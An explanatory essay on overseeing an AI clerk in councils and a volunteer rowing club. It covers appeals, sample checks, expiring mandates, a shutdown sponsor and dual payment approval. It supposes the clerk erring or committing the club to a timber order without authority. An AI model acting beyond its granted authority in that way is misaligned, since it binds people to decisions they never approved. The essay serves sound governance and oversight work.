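The people affected by a decision often know something no auditor would think to check. The rowing club knows its own account number and whether it sent the insurance certificate. To use this knowledge, it needs to be told the decision and the reasons for it, and be able to appeal to someone who can change the result. That person should start with the application rather than the AI adviser's summary, to avoid repeating any mistake in it.

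American health insurance gives some evidence on how well appeals work. In 2023 private insurers in Medicare Advantage, part of the US health programme for older people, refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed more than 80 per cent of those, according to the health research organisation KFF. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the unchallenged refusals were probably sounder on average. But appeals corrected many decisions and most refusals were never appealed, so a group that receives few complaints about its AI system can't assume that the system makes few mistakes.

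Members also need a way to object before the vote. Many councils pass routine items as a single list, and any member can ask to have one taken off and debated separately. Members could have the same right over anything an AI clerk has sorted, including applications it put at the bottom or marked incomplete. Using this right takes a few minutes of a meeting and gives a lone member more power than an AI devil's advocate, which the others can ignore.

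### A mandate that runs out

A software contract often continues until somebody cancels it. If the council instead gives its AI system a one-year mandate, the system stops unless members vote to renew it. Before the vote, they should see the results of the sample checks, the complaints and how many succeeded, and how often they departed from the system's advice.

Microsoft offers a simpler form of renewal. O'Connor reports that organisations can require someone to reconfirm each agent at intervals of 30 to 730 days, and that the software disables or deletes any agent that is not reconfirmed. The feature was still in preview in autumn 2026. It can catch agents that everybody has forgotten, but one person's click is little evidence that the group still wants an agent.

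American states have tried compulsory renewal on a larger scale. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that closed many state agencies on a set date unless the legislature renewed them, and more than 30 other states followed. Several later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. A yearly vote on whether to keep an AI clerk could easily become a formality too.

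Renewal also gives members little power if they can't manage without the system. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a worse fallback lets the agenda setter ask for more. If refusing to renew leaves the council without minutes or sorted applications, it will accept almost any price or change of terms from the vendor. The council can improve its fallback by keeping its records in a format that other software can read and having someone prepare one meeting a year without AI.

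### A rowing club with no staff

Suppose the rowing club has 80 members and a committee of five volunteers, and its AI clerk takes about 60 actions a month, answering emails, drafting minutes and preparing payments. The club can't build its own version of Harness-MU or hire an auditor, but it can use a simple form of most of these safeguards. The times below are rough guesses.

| Safeguard | What the club does | Volunteers' time |
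|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Keeps medical and disciplinary files where the AI clerk can't open them | One evening |
| Sponsor | Names one committee member and a deputy, and tests that both can switch the system off | One hour a year |
| Separate payment | Has the bank require two members to approve each payment | A few minutes per payment |
| Record | Reads each decision aloud before the vote and keeps the recording until the period for objections ends | Ten minutes per meeting |
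| Sample | Asks a member who didn't set up the system to check ten actions | 50 minutes a month |
| Objections | Puts the secretary's name and address on every message the AI clerk sends | Depends on the complaints |
| Renewal | Votes at the annual meeting, with the system stopping if members don't renew it | 15 minutes a year |

If 2 per cent of the AI clerk's actions are wrong, a volunteer who checks ten actions a month has only an 18 per cent chance of finding an error in any one month. Over a year, 120 checks raise the chance to 91 per cent, if the volunteer recognises the errors. The club would probably learn that its clerk makes mistakes, but perhaps not in time to stop a particular one.

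The bank's approval rule doesn't prevent the AI clerk from ordering 1,800 dollars' worth of timber by email, because the order may bind the club before it pays anything. The club can tell the timber yard in writing that an order counts only when the treasurer confirms it, which removes the AI clerk's apparent authority to order alone. The letter costs nothing, but the club has to remember to send one to each new supplier.

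Clubs find it harder to get volunteers than money. The volunteer who understands the software best will probably set it up, sponsor it and explain it to everyone else, and she may also be the treasurer. At the least, the two people who approve payments and the person who checks the sample should be someone other than her. That takes three other reliable volunteers, or two if one of the approvers also does the checking. A club that has only her can still let the AI clerk draft letters and minutes, but shouldn't give the clerk access to the bank account.
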